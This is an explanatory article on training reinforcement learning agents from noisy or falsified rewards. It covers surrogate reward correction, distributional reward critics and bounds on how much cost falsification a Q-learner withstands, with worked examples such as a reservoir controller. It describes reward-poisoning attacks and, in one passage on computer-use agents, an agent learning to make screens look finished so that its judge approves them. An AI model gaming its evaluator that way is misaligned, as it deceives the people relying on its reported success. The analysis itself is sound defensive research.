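# Training reinforcement learning agents on perturbed rewards, and why it does not prepare them for a changed environment

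## What is a perturbed reward, and what stays unchanged during training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it increasingly chooses the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Engineers have trained programs this way to play Go and video games, and to control robots, vehicles and power grids. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network with many layers.

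The agent's only guide to what its trainer wants is the reward it receives, called the observed reward. The true reward is the one that expresses what the trainer wants the agent to achieve. A perturbed reward is any observed reward that differs from the true one. The two often differ because a sensor misreads, an intruder tampers with the signal, or the trainer distorts it on purpose.

Some methods for learning from perturbed rewards work well when their assumptions hold. But an agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its reward. It may train in one environment and then have to act in another, where the floor is more slippery or the camera is at a different angle. Whether training on perturbed rewards helps with such changes depends on what the agent experiences during training, which takes some formalism to state precisely.

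### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition dynamics $T(s'|s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition dynamics give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Often the agent cannot observe the state directly and receives only an observation, such as a camera image. The model then also includes a rule for which observations each state produces, and is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

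A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write out as a sum over actions and next states. A shorter form uses $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over both and $r$ for the immediate reward:

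$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to. The Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same quantity with the first action already chosen. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

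Q-learning estimates those numbers without knowing the dynamics or the reward function in advance. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it corrects the entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the best Q-value available from the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this difference the agent closes at each step. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network.

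In that update, the agent receives two quantities from outside, $r$ and $s'$. A perturbed reward replaces $r$, while $s'$ still comes from the original transition dynamics. Perturbed rewards can change which actions look attractive, and therefore how often the agent visits each state, but they do not change the probability of reaching each next state from a given state and action.

### Four places where training and deployment can differ

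A car that learned to drive in a simulator may have been trained on a wrong reward. For example, a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describes an attacker who changes a reward from +1 to −1. The car's observations may also mislead it, as when a vehicle that does not exist appears ahead and to the right. Its actions may differ from the ones it chose, so that it decides to go straight but turns right. The dynamics may also differ from the simulator's, so that when the car changes lanes, the traffic around it reacts in a way that the simulated traffic never did.

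Schott and colleagues cover all of this with one formula, which defines an alteration as a function that can modify any component of the decision process. They then concentrate on the observations and the dynamics. They count a disturbed action as a change in dynamics rather than as a separate category because, from the agent's side, a steering command that is carried out wrongly is equivalent to one that has a different effect on the world.

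The two types they keep affect the car differently. A false observation at one moment affects the rest of the drive only if it changes the car's action at that moment. Altered dynamics put the car in a different state whichever action it takes, and the rest of the drive continues from that state. Protection against one therefore doesn't imply protection against the other. For example, a driving policy that copes with specks on the camera lens may still brake badly on ice.

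The reward stands apart from the rest. Schott and colleagues leave changes to it out of their study, on the ground that they pose no robustness problem in use, "since the reward function is only used during training". A finished policy turns observations into actions and consults no reward at all. The damage from a bad reward happens earlier, while the policy is taking shape, and the agent carries it into deployment as a wrong idea of what to do. (An agent that goes on learning after deployment still reads a reward, and for such an agent the exemption lapses.)

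### Three practices with one name

"Reward perturbation" covers at least three activities, and results about one of them do not carry over to the others without an argument.

In one setting, the agent must learn despite a noisy reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns its reward from a faulty dust sensor that, some fixed fraction of the time, reports a clean floor as dirty or a dirty one as clean. The error is unintended and follows a fixed distribution. The aim is to learn the policy that the robot would have learned from a perfect sensor. The best-known approach computes a surrogate reward, a corrected number whose average equals the true reward. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the inventors of this correction, Wang and colleagues, had inherent, application-specific and adversarial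 sources of noise in mind. Adversarial noise fits this setting only if it follows a fixed distribution, and a competent adversary has no reason to keep to one.

Withstanding a falsified reward is a different problem. Suppose a delivery drone earns reward for each metre it moves closer to its destination, and computes the distance from GPS. An attacker broadcasts a false positioning signal, and the drone collects reward for progress while it drifts off course. In this problem, the attacker chooses the errors for a purpose, usually to make the learner adopt a particular policy, and the defender wants to know how much an attacker with a given budget and given knowledge can achieve. If the drone also steers by GPS, the attack corrupts its observations as well as its reward.

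The falsification can be crude. Ilahi and colleagues describe an experiment by Han and colleagues on an agent that manages a computer network, in which the attacker flips a yes-or-no reward a certain number of times. An attacker can also perturb rewards without falsifying any number. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Sarkar and colleagues in which the attacker delays rewards at random or leaves some of them out. This reduced deep Q-networks on Atari games to nearly random play. A genuine reward that arrives late is credited to whichever action the agent took in the meantime.

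The remaining practice is to add noise to a correct reward on purpose. A trainer teaching a robot to walk knows the right score for every step, but adds a small random bonus, hoping the robot will try more gaits before settling on one. There is no error to correct and no opponent, and the trainer can switch the noise off at any time. Wu and colleagues mention one system of roughly this kind, ReLara, in which a second agent generates extra rewards for the first. These rewards are random early in training, which encourages exploration, and later carry information about which actions are promising.

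### What "unchanged environment" means

All three practices normally vary only the reward and leave the training environment's dynamics, observations and layout (the map, the track, the arrangement of obstacles) unchanged. Wu and colleagues likewise describe reward attacks as ones in which the attacker biases the reward signal but keeps the environment's dynamics the same.

An unchanged environment can still be unpredictable, because transition dynamics are probabilities. If a robot slips on a floor one time in five, the environment is unchanged as long as that probability stays the same. The agent will slip during training and learn to allow for it. It cannot allow for slipping if the probability was zero in training and is one in five afterwards.

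In a toy example, a robot can reach its charging dock in two moves along a ledge or in four moves by a detour. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else, and the attempt ends when it reaches the dock or falls off the ledge. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 on the second move and 0.9³, or about 0.73, on the fourth. The table gives each route's average return in the rewards the robot observes.

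| Situation | Ledge | Detour | Route that looks better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry ledge, correct reward | 0.90 | 0.73 | Ledge |
| Dry ledge, dock sensor misses 30% of arrivals | 0.63 | 0.51 | Ledge |
| Dry ledge, adversary subtracts 0.3 from the first step along it | 0.60 | 0.73 | Detour |
| Dry ledge, trainer adds random bonuses that average zero | 0.90 | 0.73 | Ledge |
| Wet ledge (20% chance of a fall at each move), correct reward | 0.58 | 0.73 | Detour |

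Every row with a dry ledge describes the same environment. The robot can walk the ledge ten thousand times there without falling, so its estimates never account for falling. A perfect correction for the faulty sensor or the adversary brings the figure for the ledge back to 0.90, which is right when the ledge is dry but much too high when it is wet.

The adversary's interference happens to steer the robot to the route that would be best if the ledge were wet. This is a coincidence, because the penalty of 0.3 is unrelated to the chance of slipping. If the adversary had put a bonus on the ledge instead, the robot would have favored the ledge even more strongly. Still, the example shows that a well-chosen penalty could imitate a change in dynamics, at least in a case this small.

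### How the surveys classify these methods

Surveys mostly classify attacks by the component they target. Ilahi and colleagues use four classes: state, reward, action and model, where "model" means the agent's own learned parameters. Three of the 28 attacks they tabulate target the reward. In one of these, Huang and Zhu falsify the cost signal of a Q-learning agent that runs a water reservoir. Lei and colleagues put state and action in one class and give environment and reward a class each.

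The classes overlap, though. Rakhsha and colleagues have studied an attacker who can poison both the rewards and the transition dynamics. Ilahi and colleagues classify this work under reward attacks, Lei and colleagues under the security of the environment, and Wu and colleagues under manipulation of the environment, which they treat as a type of attack on the state. Wu and colleagues list ReLara among the reward attacks, although its purpose is to help the agent learn.

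Ilahi and colleagues use "robust learning" to name a type of defence, meaning training that protects against attacks made during training. They include two reward methods, the correction by Wang and colleagues and a neural network that Kumar and colleagues use to filter out noisy rewards, and both fit the definition. Wu and colleagues, writing in October 2025, define the term more broadly, as learning that aims at policies with stronger resistance to environmental changes, adversarial inputs and other threats. They also list the correction by Wang and colleagues under robust learning, alongside methods that deal with disturbed actions and disturbed environments.

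Wu and colleagues' summary of defences lists reward correction as effective only against reward perturbation attacks. It lists a neighbouring method, by Smirnova and colleagues, for environmental perturbation. The heading wrongly suggests that correcting rewards also helps an agent in a changed environment, because it groups methods by their general approach rather than by what they protect against.

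In their discussions of reward attacks and defences, none of the four surveys states outright that training on perturbed rewards fails to prepare an agent for a changed environment, though their more general remarks suggest it. Ilahi and colleagues observe that most defences work only against the type of attack they target. Wu and colleagues agree, and add that deployment conditions may drift from the training data and lead the agent to make wrong decisions, but they say this about defences in general, not reward correction specifically.

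Schott and colleagues come closest to saying that agents learn nothing about new dynamics from practice with reward errors when they remark that the reward plays no part once training is over. But their remark is only about what reward errors can do to a finished policy. The broader claim is an inference from how the learning update works. That inference is fairly safe for a learner like the robot on the ledge, which never slipped, but it is weaker support than an experiment that trains agents on perturbed rewards and then changes their environment.

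## How can an agent learn the right behaviour from noisy rewards?

Some reward noise needs no correction. If a sensor's errors average zero, they cancel out over many attempts, and the agent learns the same behaviour more slowly. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this for REINFORCE, an older learning method that makes an action more likely when high rewards have followed it. Such noise makes individual updates more erratic but does not change the average update. A trainer who pays people to label rewards can then weigh the price of careful labels against the extra attempts that cheaper labels require.

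Errors on a yes-or-no reward cannot cancel like this, because a 1 can only be misread as too low and a 0 only as too high. The observed reward is therefore wrong on average in both cases. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) try to correct this bias with a surrogate reward. They adapt a correction that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013 for classifiers that learn from mislabelled examples.

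### The surrogate reward

The cleaning robot with the faulty dust sensor should receive 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. Suppose the sensor misreads a true 1 as 0 30% of the time, and a true 0 as 1 10% of the time. The robot can't tell which readings are wrong. But it can replace every 1 it sees with some other number $\hat r_1$, and every 0 with $\hat r_0$, so that the replacements average out to the truth. On a clean floor, seven readings in ten are 1. On a dirty floor, one reading in ten is 1. That gives two equations:

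$$0.7\,\hat r_1+0.3\,\hat r_0=1,\qquad 0.1\,\hat r_1+0.9\,\hat r_0=0$$

The solution is $\hat r_1=1.5$ and $\hat r_0\approx-0.167$. The average surrogate reward is then 1.05 − 0.05 = 1 for a clean floor and 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 for a dirty one. These averages equal the true rewards, although no single surrogate reward does.

For any two reward levels $r_+$ and $r_-$, let $e_+$ be the probability that the sensor misreads $r_+$ as $r_-$, and $e_-$ the probability of the opposite error. The surrogate reward is

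$$\hat r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+-e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}&\text{if the agent observes } r_+\\[2ex]\dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_--e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}&\text{if the agent observes } r_-\end{cases}$$

With more than two levels, the error rates go into a confusion matrix $C$. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the probability that the agent observes level $R_k$ when the true level is $R_j$. Each true level contributes one equation of the kind above, and together they read $C\hat{\mathbf R}=\mathbf R$, where $\mathbf R$ lists the true levels and $\hat{\mathbf R}$ the surrogates. Multiplying by the inverse matrix solves them all at once:

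$$\hat{\mathbf R}=C^{-1}\mathbf R$$

For the cleaning robot, if we list the reward 0 before the reward 1, the matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), and its inverse gives the same values, −0.167 and 1.5.

When a reward can take any value in a range, such as one for how upright a pendulum is, Wang and colleagues cut the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Finer intervals lose less detail but make the matrix bigger and harder to learn. If the sensor's error rates differ from state to state, the agent can keep a separate matrix for each state.

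Q-learning averages rewards over many visits to the same state, so rewards that are right on average should lead to the right Q-values. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states, Q-learning on surrogate rewards converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if the agent knows $C$ and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. These Q-values are optimal for the training environment, because the proof assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same.

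### What the correction costs

Surrogate rewards vary more than the readings they replace. On a clean floor, the robot's raw readings have a variance of 0.21 and its surrogate rewards have a variance of 0.58. A perfect sensor's readings would have no variance. The correction widens the gap between the two possible values from 1 to 1.67, and the variance grows with the square of the gap.

The size of the stretch depends on the determinant of $C$, which for two reward levels is $1-e_+-e_-$. Wang and colleagues show that the variance of the surrogate reward is at most $M^2R_{\max}^2/\det(C)^2$, where $M$ is the number of levels and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. They also bound the number of samples needed by an idealised form of Q-learning that can try any action in any state on request. This bound is larger than the one for true rewards by a factor on the order of $1/\det(C)^2$. The factor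 is about 2.8 for the cleaning robot, 25 if both error rates are 40%, and 100 if both are 45%.

The method fails when the two error rates add up to 1. For example, a sensor that misreads 60% of true 1s and 40% of true 0s reports a 1 in 40% of its readings, whatever the state of the floor. Those readings carry no information, and the formula divides by a determinant of zero. When the error rates add up to more than 1, the readings become useful again if they are reversed. Anyone who knows that a sensor is wrong nine times out of ten can flip its readings and be right nine times out of ten.

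Near the breakdown point, a trainer can use a weighted mix of the observed and surrogate rewards. The mix varies less than the surrogate rewards alone, but it brings back some of the bias.

### Estimating the error rates

Trainers rarely know the error rates in advance, so Wang and colleagues estimate them during training with a majority vote. For each pair of state and action, the agent stores the rewards it has observed and takes the most common one as the true reward. If a pair has produced seventy 1s and thirty 0s, the agent takes 1 as the true reward and counts the thirty 0s as errors. It pools these counts over all pairs to estimate $C$, and updates the estimate as it observes more rewards. In a small test problem, Wang and colleagues changed the error rates three times during training. The estimates followed these changes because the agent discarded old observations.

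The vote only makes sense if the true reward is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. If a slot machine pays out on 70% of pulls and the sensor is perfect, the agent sees 70% 1s and 30% 0s. It would see the same if the machine always paid out and the sensor missed 30% of the payouts, so it can't tell the two cases apart, however many times it pulls. The surrogate formula itself works for random rewards too, as long as someone supplies $C$.

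The vote also has to pick the right winner, which with two levels requires each error rate to be below one half. This is stricter than the formula's condition, which only rules out error rates that add up to exactly 1.

Finally, the agent has to return to the same state often enough to hold a vote, which is a problem when states are continuous or consist of images. Wang and colleagues sort similar states into groups, using 80 groups for a cart with a pole on it and 16,000 for a pendulum. For Atari video games, they treat a batch of 32 neighbouring images as one state and remember only the latest 1,000 such states. With larger groups, an apparent misreading is more often a correct reading from a slightly different situation.

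### When uncorrected noise does harm

Often the agent would have found the right policy without any correction. With rewards of 1 and 0 and the same error rates in every state, the average observed reward for a true reward $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=e_-+(1-e_+-e_-)\,r$$

where $\tilde r$ is the observed reward. The cleaning robot's sensor turns $r$ into $0.1+0.6r$. The noise shrinks the reward and adds a constant. As long as the error rates sum to less than 1, the multiplier is positive, so a better state still looks better.

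The constant matters when the agent can influence how long an attempt lasts. If every attempt lasts equally long, or no attempt ever ends, the constant is harmless because every policy collects the same amount of it. For example, the robot that can reach its charging dock by a dry ledge or a longer detour might have a dock sensor that misses 30% of arrivals and reports a false arrival on 10% of all other moves. The attempt ends only when the robot really docks.

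| Behaviour | Average return, true rewards | Average return, noisy rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ledge | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Detour | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Pacing back and forth forever | 0 | 1.00 |

Although the error rates sum to only 0.4, the noise reverses the whole ranking. A robot that learns from these rewards will never charge its battery, because it gets more reward from false arrivals than from a real one. Surrogate rewards restore the values in the left-hand column.

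A negative constant has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to finish early. In CartPole, a standard test for learning algorithms, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, and receives +1 for every step until the pole tips too far or 200 steps have passed. Wang and colleagues added noise that turns a +1 into a −1 with probability $e$, so the average observed reward per step is $(1-e)-e=1-2e$. This average is positive when $e$ is below 0.5, so balancing for as long as possible remains the best policy. If $e$ is above 0.5, each extra step reduces the total observed reward on average, and the agent does best by letting the pole fall.

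### What Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues report noise as a weight $\omega$ rather than an error rate. Their appendix defines $C=(1-\omega)I+\omega N$, where $I$ is the matrix for a perfect sensor and $N$ is a matrix of pure noise. For symmetric noise on two levels, $N$ always swaps the two levels, so $\omega$ is the probability $e$ of a misreading. The table gives their CartPole scores for a deep Q-network, out of a maximum of 200.

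| Noise weight | Average observed reward per step | Score with noisy rewards | Score with surrogate rewards, estimated $C$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 187.2 | 200.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 173.4 | 186.7 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 17.2 | 189.3 |

With the true confusion matrix, the score at a noise weight of 0.7 was 185.8. Without correction, the network's score drops little at 0.3 and collapses at 0.7, which fits the sign argument well. The cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random policies and keeps the best scorers, fails at a lower weight. Its score fell from 98.1 at 0.1 to 28.8 at 0.3. Balancing is still the best policy at 0.3, so noise can evidently ruin learning without changing which policy is best.

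The size of the correction's benefit is also consistent with the surrogate formula. If +1 and −1 are equally likely to flip, the formula reduces to dividing the observed reward by $1-2e$. This multiplies every reward by 1.25 at a weight of 0.1 and by 2.5 at 0.3, which changes only the scale. At 0.7 it multiplies rewards by −2.5, so each observed −1 becomes +2.5 and the agent has a reason to keep the pole up. Averaging over recent rewards, a standard way to reduce their scatter, does not reverse their sign, and an agent trained with averaging alone scored 15.6 at a weight of 0.7.

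The score of 189.3 with estimated error rates is harder to explain. When 70% of the readings are −1, a majority vote should pick −1 as the true reward in almost every state. The agent would then count the +1s as misreadings, its surrogate rewards would average about −1, and it should learn to drop the pole. Yet Wang and colleagues report estimates close to the real error rates, and they don't explain how a majority vote produced them. Their code may contain a step that the published procedure leaves out. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the score is weaker evidence than it seems that the estimated correction works when error rates exceed one half.

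They also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, on five Atari games. Surrogate rewards calculated from estimated error rates raised the average score by 84.6% at a noise weight of 0.1 (about 82% if recalculated from the printed scores) and by 80.8% at 0.3. These percentages compare total scores across all five games, so games with large scores affect them most. At 0.3, about 70% of the gain comes from Carnival, where the score rose from 919.9 to 4,094.3.

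In some games the correction made little difference or lowered the score. At a weight of 0.3, Phoenix scored 2,600.3 without correction and 2,589.1 with it, while Seaquest fell from 408.7 to 262.4. Seaquest reached 727.8 with the true confusion matrix, so the problem there was probably in estimating the error rates. But at a weight of 0.1, Alien scored slightly lower even with the true matrix (1,737.0, against 1,835.1 without correction). Wang and colleagues trained only three agents per game, so small differences could be chance. Chance could also explain the few cases in which surrogate rewards beat true rewards, which they tentatively attribute to extra exploration.

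All these scores come from testing the agent in the environment where it trained, without changes such as a heavier pole or a faster game.

### The distributional reward critic

The vote treats each state separately, so the agent can't apply what it learns about one position of the cart to nearby positions. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) instead use a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one state to similar ones.

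A generalised confusion matrix is a more general model of noise. It divides the range of rewards into equal intervals and gives the probability that noise moves a reward from any one interval to any other. The reward keeps its position within the interval. For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 in five intervals of length 2. A true reward of 3.5 lies in the second interval. If noise moves it to the fifth, the agent observes 9.5. Rewards therefore stay continuous, and the model can approximate any noise that keeps rewards within the range, with an error of at most the length of one interval.

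The distributional reward critic is a network that takes a state, an action and the next state, and outputs a probability for each interval in which the observed reward might fall. The agent trains it alongside the policy. To correct a reward, the agent shifts it by whole intervals into the most probable one. If that is the second interval in the example, the agent shifts 9.5 down by three intervals and recovers exactly 3.5, whereas the surrogate formula is right only on average.

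Ordinary classification training treats all wrong intervals as equally wrong. Early in training nearly all rewards are low, and a critic trained this way learns to predict "low" for everything, including the rare good moves. Chen and colleagues therefore give more weight to observations that lie far from the critic's prediction. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this raised the average score from 851.5 to 2,127.3.

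The basic critic must be given the number of intervals and the range of rewards. A general version estimates both. To estimate the number of intervals, it trains several critics with different numbers and compares their prediction errors, which rise up to the true number of intervals and then level off. It estimates the range from the rewards of the latest 20 rounds of training, ignoring the top and bottom 1%.

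Both versions still assume that the noise depends only on the true reward, and that the true reward follows from the state, the action and the next state. They also rely on a kind of majority vote, since the agent treats the most probable interval as the correct one. With two reward levels, this method must fail once the error rate exceeds one half. Chen and colleagues tested CartPole only with error rates up to 0.4.

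They compared their critics with uncorrected learning, with surrogate rewards, and with a method by Romoff and colleagues that predicts the average observed reward to reduce scatter. The main tests covered 48 settings, combining four simulated robots, three numbers of intervals and four noise levels. The basic critic achieved the best score or came within 5% of it in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method. The general version also reached 44, in a separate comparison with methods that need no prior information. The table shows some of the scores, where higher is better. The noise level is the share of rewards that noise moves to another interval, and the robot tasks in the table use ten intervals.

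| Task and noise level | No correction | Surrogate rewards, true matrix | Basic critic | General critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, 0.1 | 394 | 264 | 455 | not reported |
| CartPole, 0.3 | 278 | 352 | 435 | not reported |
| Pendulum, 0.7 | −323 | −291 | −149 | −178 |
| Hopper, 0.5 | 2,188 | 2,632 | 2,687 | 2,664 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 948 | 763 | 2,279 | 2,259 |
| Walker2d, 0.5 | 1,464 | 884 | 2,238 | 2,170 |

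(These CartPole scores come from a version with a higher maximum than 200, so they don't compare with the earlier ones.)

Surrogate rewards did far worse here than in Wang and colleagues' own tests, and in several cases worse than no correction, even though the agent had the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The surrogate formula uses only the observed reward and ignores the state and action, which also carry information about the true reward. It also has a scaling factor that strongly affects the results, which they left at 1 for the robots because it can't be tuned without seeing true rewards. A better scale might narrow the gap, so the table probably overstates the critics' advantage somewhat, but a trainer with only noisy rewards couldn't tune the factor either.

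The critics are weaker with fewer intervals, as one would expect from a method that relies on a vote. At a noise level of 0.7, the basic critic scored 2,250 on HalfCheetah with sixteen intervals and −3 with six. Chen and colleagues explain that with fewer intervals, the misreadings spread less evenly, so one wrong interval can collect more readings than the right one. As in the earlier experiments, only the reward was wrong, and the robots' bodies and the ground stayed the same.

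### Correcting rewards without a vote

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, avoid estimating the confusion matrix altogether. (Two of them also worked on the surrogate reward.) They object that the estimate is inefficient when there are many states and that its errors build up over a sequence of decisions. Their agent instead subtracts from each observed reward another observed reward, which it draws at random from elsewhere in its experience. Both contain the same constant from the noise, so the constant cancels. What remains, for rewards of 1 and 0, averages

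$$(1-e_+-e_-)(r-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average true reward across the random draws. The agent needs to know only that the error rates sum to less than 1, and it pays the same price in samples as with surrogate rewards.

However, the subtraction replaces the old constant with a new one. In CartPole every true reward is +1, so $r$ and $\bar r$ are equal, the result averages zero, and the agent has no reason to keep the pole up. A trainer can avoid this by subtracting only a fraction of the random reward, and Wang, Guo and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to the fraction. But their proof that the agent finds the best policy assumes that the constant does not change which policy is best, which is true only if the agent cannot change how long an attempt lasts.

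More recent work has mostly kept the surrogate formula and looked for better error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, train agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A second model looks at the final screenshot and judges whether the agent has completed its task, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The judge makes mistakes, and the agent has no supply of identical attempts to vote on. So Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks, label the outcomes correctly, and count the judge's errors separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) apply the same correction to the programs that mark language models' answers.)

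Labelled examples remove two of the vote's restrictions. The true reward no longer has to be deterministic, and one error rate can exceed one half as long as the two rates sum to less than 1. Across three benchmarks, the average success rate of agents trained on corrected rewards was 12.6 percentage points higher than before training, and 5.1 points higher than that of agents trained on the judge's raw verdicts. On OSWorld, the Linux benchmark, the success rate rose from 28.3% before training to 43.2% after.

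The 5.1-point gain is a little surprising, because the judge gives one reward at the end of each attempt, so its errors should shrink and shift the reward without changing which policy is best. The correction probably helped the agents learn faster within a limited amount of training, as rescaling may have done in CartPole at low noise. The correction also relies on the judge's error rates staying constant. If an agent learns to produce screens that look finished, the judge will wrongly approve attempts more often than it did in the labelled set, and the correction will be too small.

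Unlike the CartPole and Atari agents, these agents were tested on tasks they had not practised. They had also trained on thousands of tasks across many applications, and this varied training was more effective with the corrected reward than without it. However, the operating systems were the same throughout, and Sumyk and Kosovan did not test what happens when the software responds to a click in a new way.

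## How much falsification can a learner withstand, and when is recovery impossible?

Corrections for noisy rewards work because the errors occur with fixed probabilities. An adversary can instead repeat the same error every time, so that averaging never removes it, or introduce errors only when they do the most damage. The guarantees a learner can still have depend on how large and frequent the falsifications can be, and on whether it has any other information about the true reward.

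### What the adversary may know and change

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) study a Q-learning agent while an adversary falsifies its costs. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the agent prefers the actions with the lowest Q-values.

They distinguish four kinds of adversary by what each knows. An omniscient adversary knows the transition dynamics and the true cost of every action in every state. A peer adversary knows only what the agent has seen so far. An ignorant adversary sees past costs but not the states and actions that produced them, and a blind one sees nothing. Even an omniscient adversary may be able to change costs only by a limited amount, or only in the few states where it can reach the sensor. An adversary may aim to make the agent's true costs as high as possible, or to make the agent adopt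 one particular policy.

Huang and Zhu focus on what they call stealthy attacks, in which the agent receives the same falsified cost every time it takes the same action in the same state. They prove that Q-learning still converges under such an attack, provided that the falsified costs are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Because the falsified costs are consistent, the agent can learn from them as it would from genuine ones, and it finds the best policy for the falsified costs. Smooth convergence is therefore no evidence that the costs are genuine.

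### The robust region

Suppose no cost is wrong by more than $e$, and let $E$ be the largest resulting error in any Q-value. The immediate cost in a Q-value is wrong by at most $e$ and the discounted value of the next state by at most $\gamma E$, so $E\le e+\gamma E$, which gives

$$E\le\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.8, Q-values can be wrong by up to five times the error in the costs. Huang and Zhu also tried 100 random falsifications, and the resulting errors all stayed within this bound. A later chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020), proves that the extra error is also at most a constant times the size of the falsification in temporal difference learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a given policy without looking for a better one.

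The bound also limits what the adversary can make the agent do. To adopt the adversary's target policy, the agent must come to believe that the target action has the lowest Q-value in every state. Let $D$ be the smallest change to the true Q-values that would produce this belief, measured by the entry that changes most. Since Q-values move by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, the attack must fail whenever

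$$e<(1-\gamma)D$$

The falsifications that satisfy this condition make up the robust region for that target policy. Its size depends on how clearly the agent prefers its current actions. If two actions are nearly tied, $D$ is close to zero, and only very small falsifications are guaranteed not to make the agent switch between them.

### A reservoir with three water levels

Huang and Zhu illustrate this with an agent that runs a hydroelectric reservoir. At each step the agent can open or shut a valve, which sends water through a turbine when open. Negative costs represent income from electricity. Shutting the valve at the highest water level has a high cost because the reservoir could overflow. The discount factor is 0.8.

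| Water level | Valve | True cost | Chance that the next level is highest / medium / lowest | Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | Shut | 30 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 8.71 |
| Highest | Open | −5 | 30% / 70% / 0% | −26.61 |
| Medium | Shut | 6 | 60% / 40% / 0% | −15.47 |
| Medium | Open | −10 | 10% / 20% / 70% | −27.19 |
| Lowest | Shut | 0 | 10% / 50% / 40% | −19.12 |
| Lowest | Open | 0 | 0% / 0% / 100% | −15.30 |

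The best policy is to open the valve at the highest and medium levels and shut it at the lowest, so that the reservoir can refill. The adversary wants the agent to shut the valve at the highest level as well.

The two Q-values at the highest level are 35.32 apart. The smallest change that reverses their order moves each by half that amount, so $D$ is 17.66. Multiplying by 1 − 0.8 gives 3.53. An adversary that can change each cost by at most 3.53 cannot succeed, even if it falsifies all six.

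By our own calculation, which is not in Huang and Zhu's paper, the true threshold is five times the guaranteed figure: the adversary must be able to change each cost by about 17.66. Suppose it lowers the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level by $\delta$ and raises the other five costs by $\delta$. Every step of the best policy now costs $\delta$ more, which adds $5\delta$ to its long-run cost from any level. The Q-value of opening the valve at the highest level therefore rises by $5\delta$. The Q-value of shutting it there rises by only $3\delta$, because the immediate cost falls by $\delta$ while later costs add $0.8\times5\delta=4\delta$. The gap between the two Q-values closes by $2\delta$, so $\delta$ has to exceed about 17.66.

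No other combination of changes does better. Huang and Zhu give exact conditions under which falsified costs produce a given policy, and for the highest level their condition reduces to $6\delta>105.97$, the same threshold.

The guarantee is so cautious here because most of the error in the Q-values is common to both actions, so it does not affect which one looks better. The errors would not cancel in this way if the agent's first choice committed it forever to one of two rooms. An adversary could then raise every cost in one room and lower every cost in the other, so the errors would add up in full and the bound would be exact.

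The robust region also shrinks as the difference in cost between actions falls. For some of their plots, Huang and Zhu set the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level to 9 instead of 30. The gap between the Q-values is then 14.32, and the guarantee covers only falsifications below 1.43.

Falsifying the cost at one water level can change what the agent does at another. Suppose the adversary raises the cost of opening the valve at the medium level from −10 to 2 and leaves the other costs alone. By our calculation, the agent still opens the valve at the medium level, because shutting it would be worse. But it now opens the valve at the lowest level too, so the reservoir never refills. Saving water at the lowest level was worthwhile only for the electricity the agent could sell once the water had risen. Huang and Zhu's plots show the same effect.

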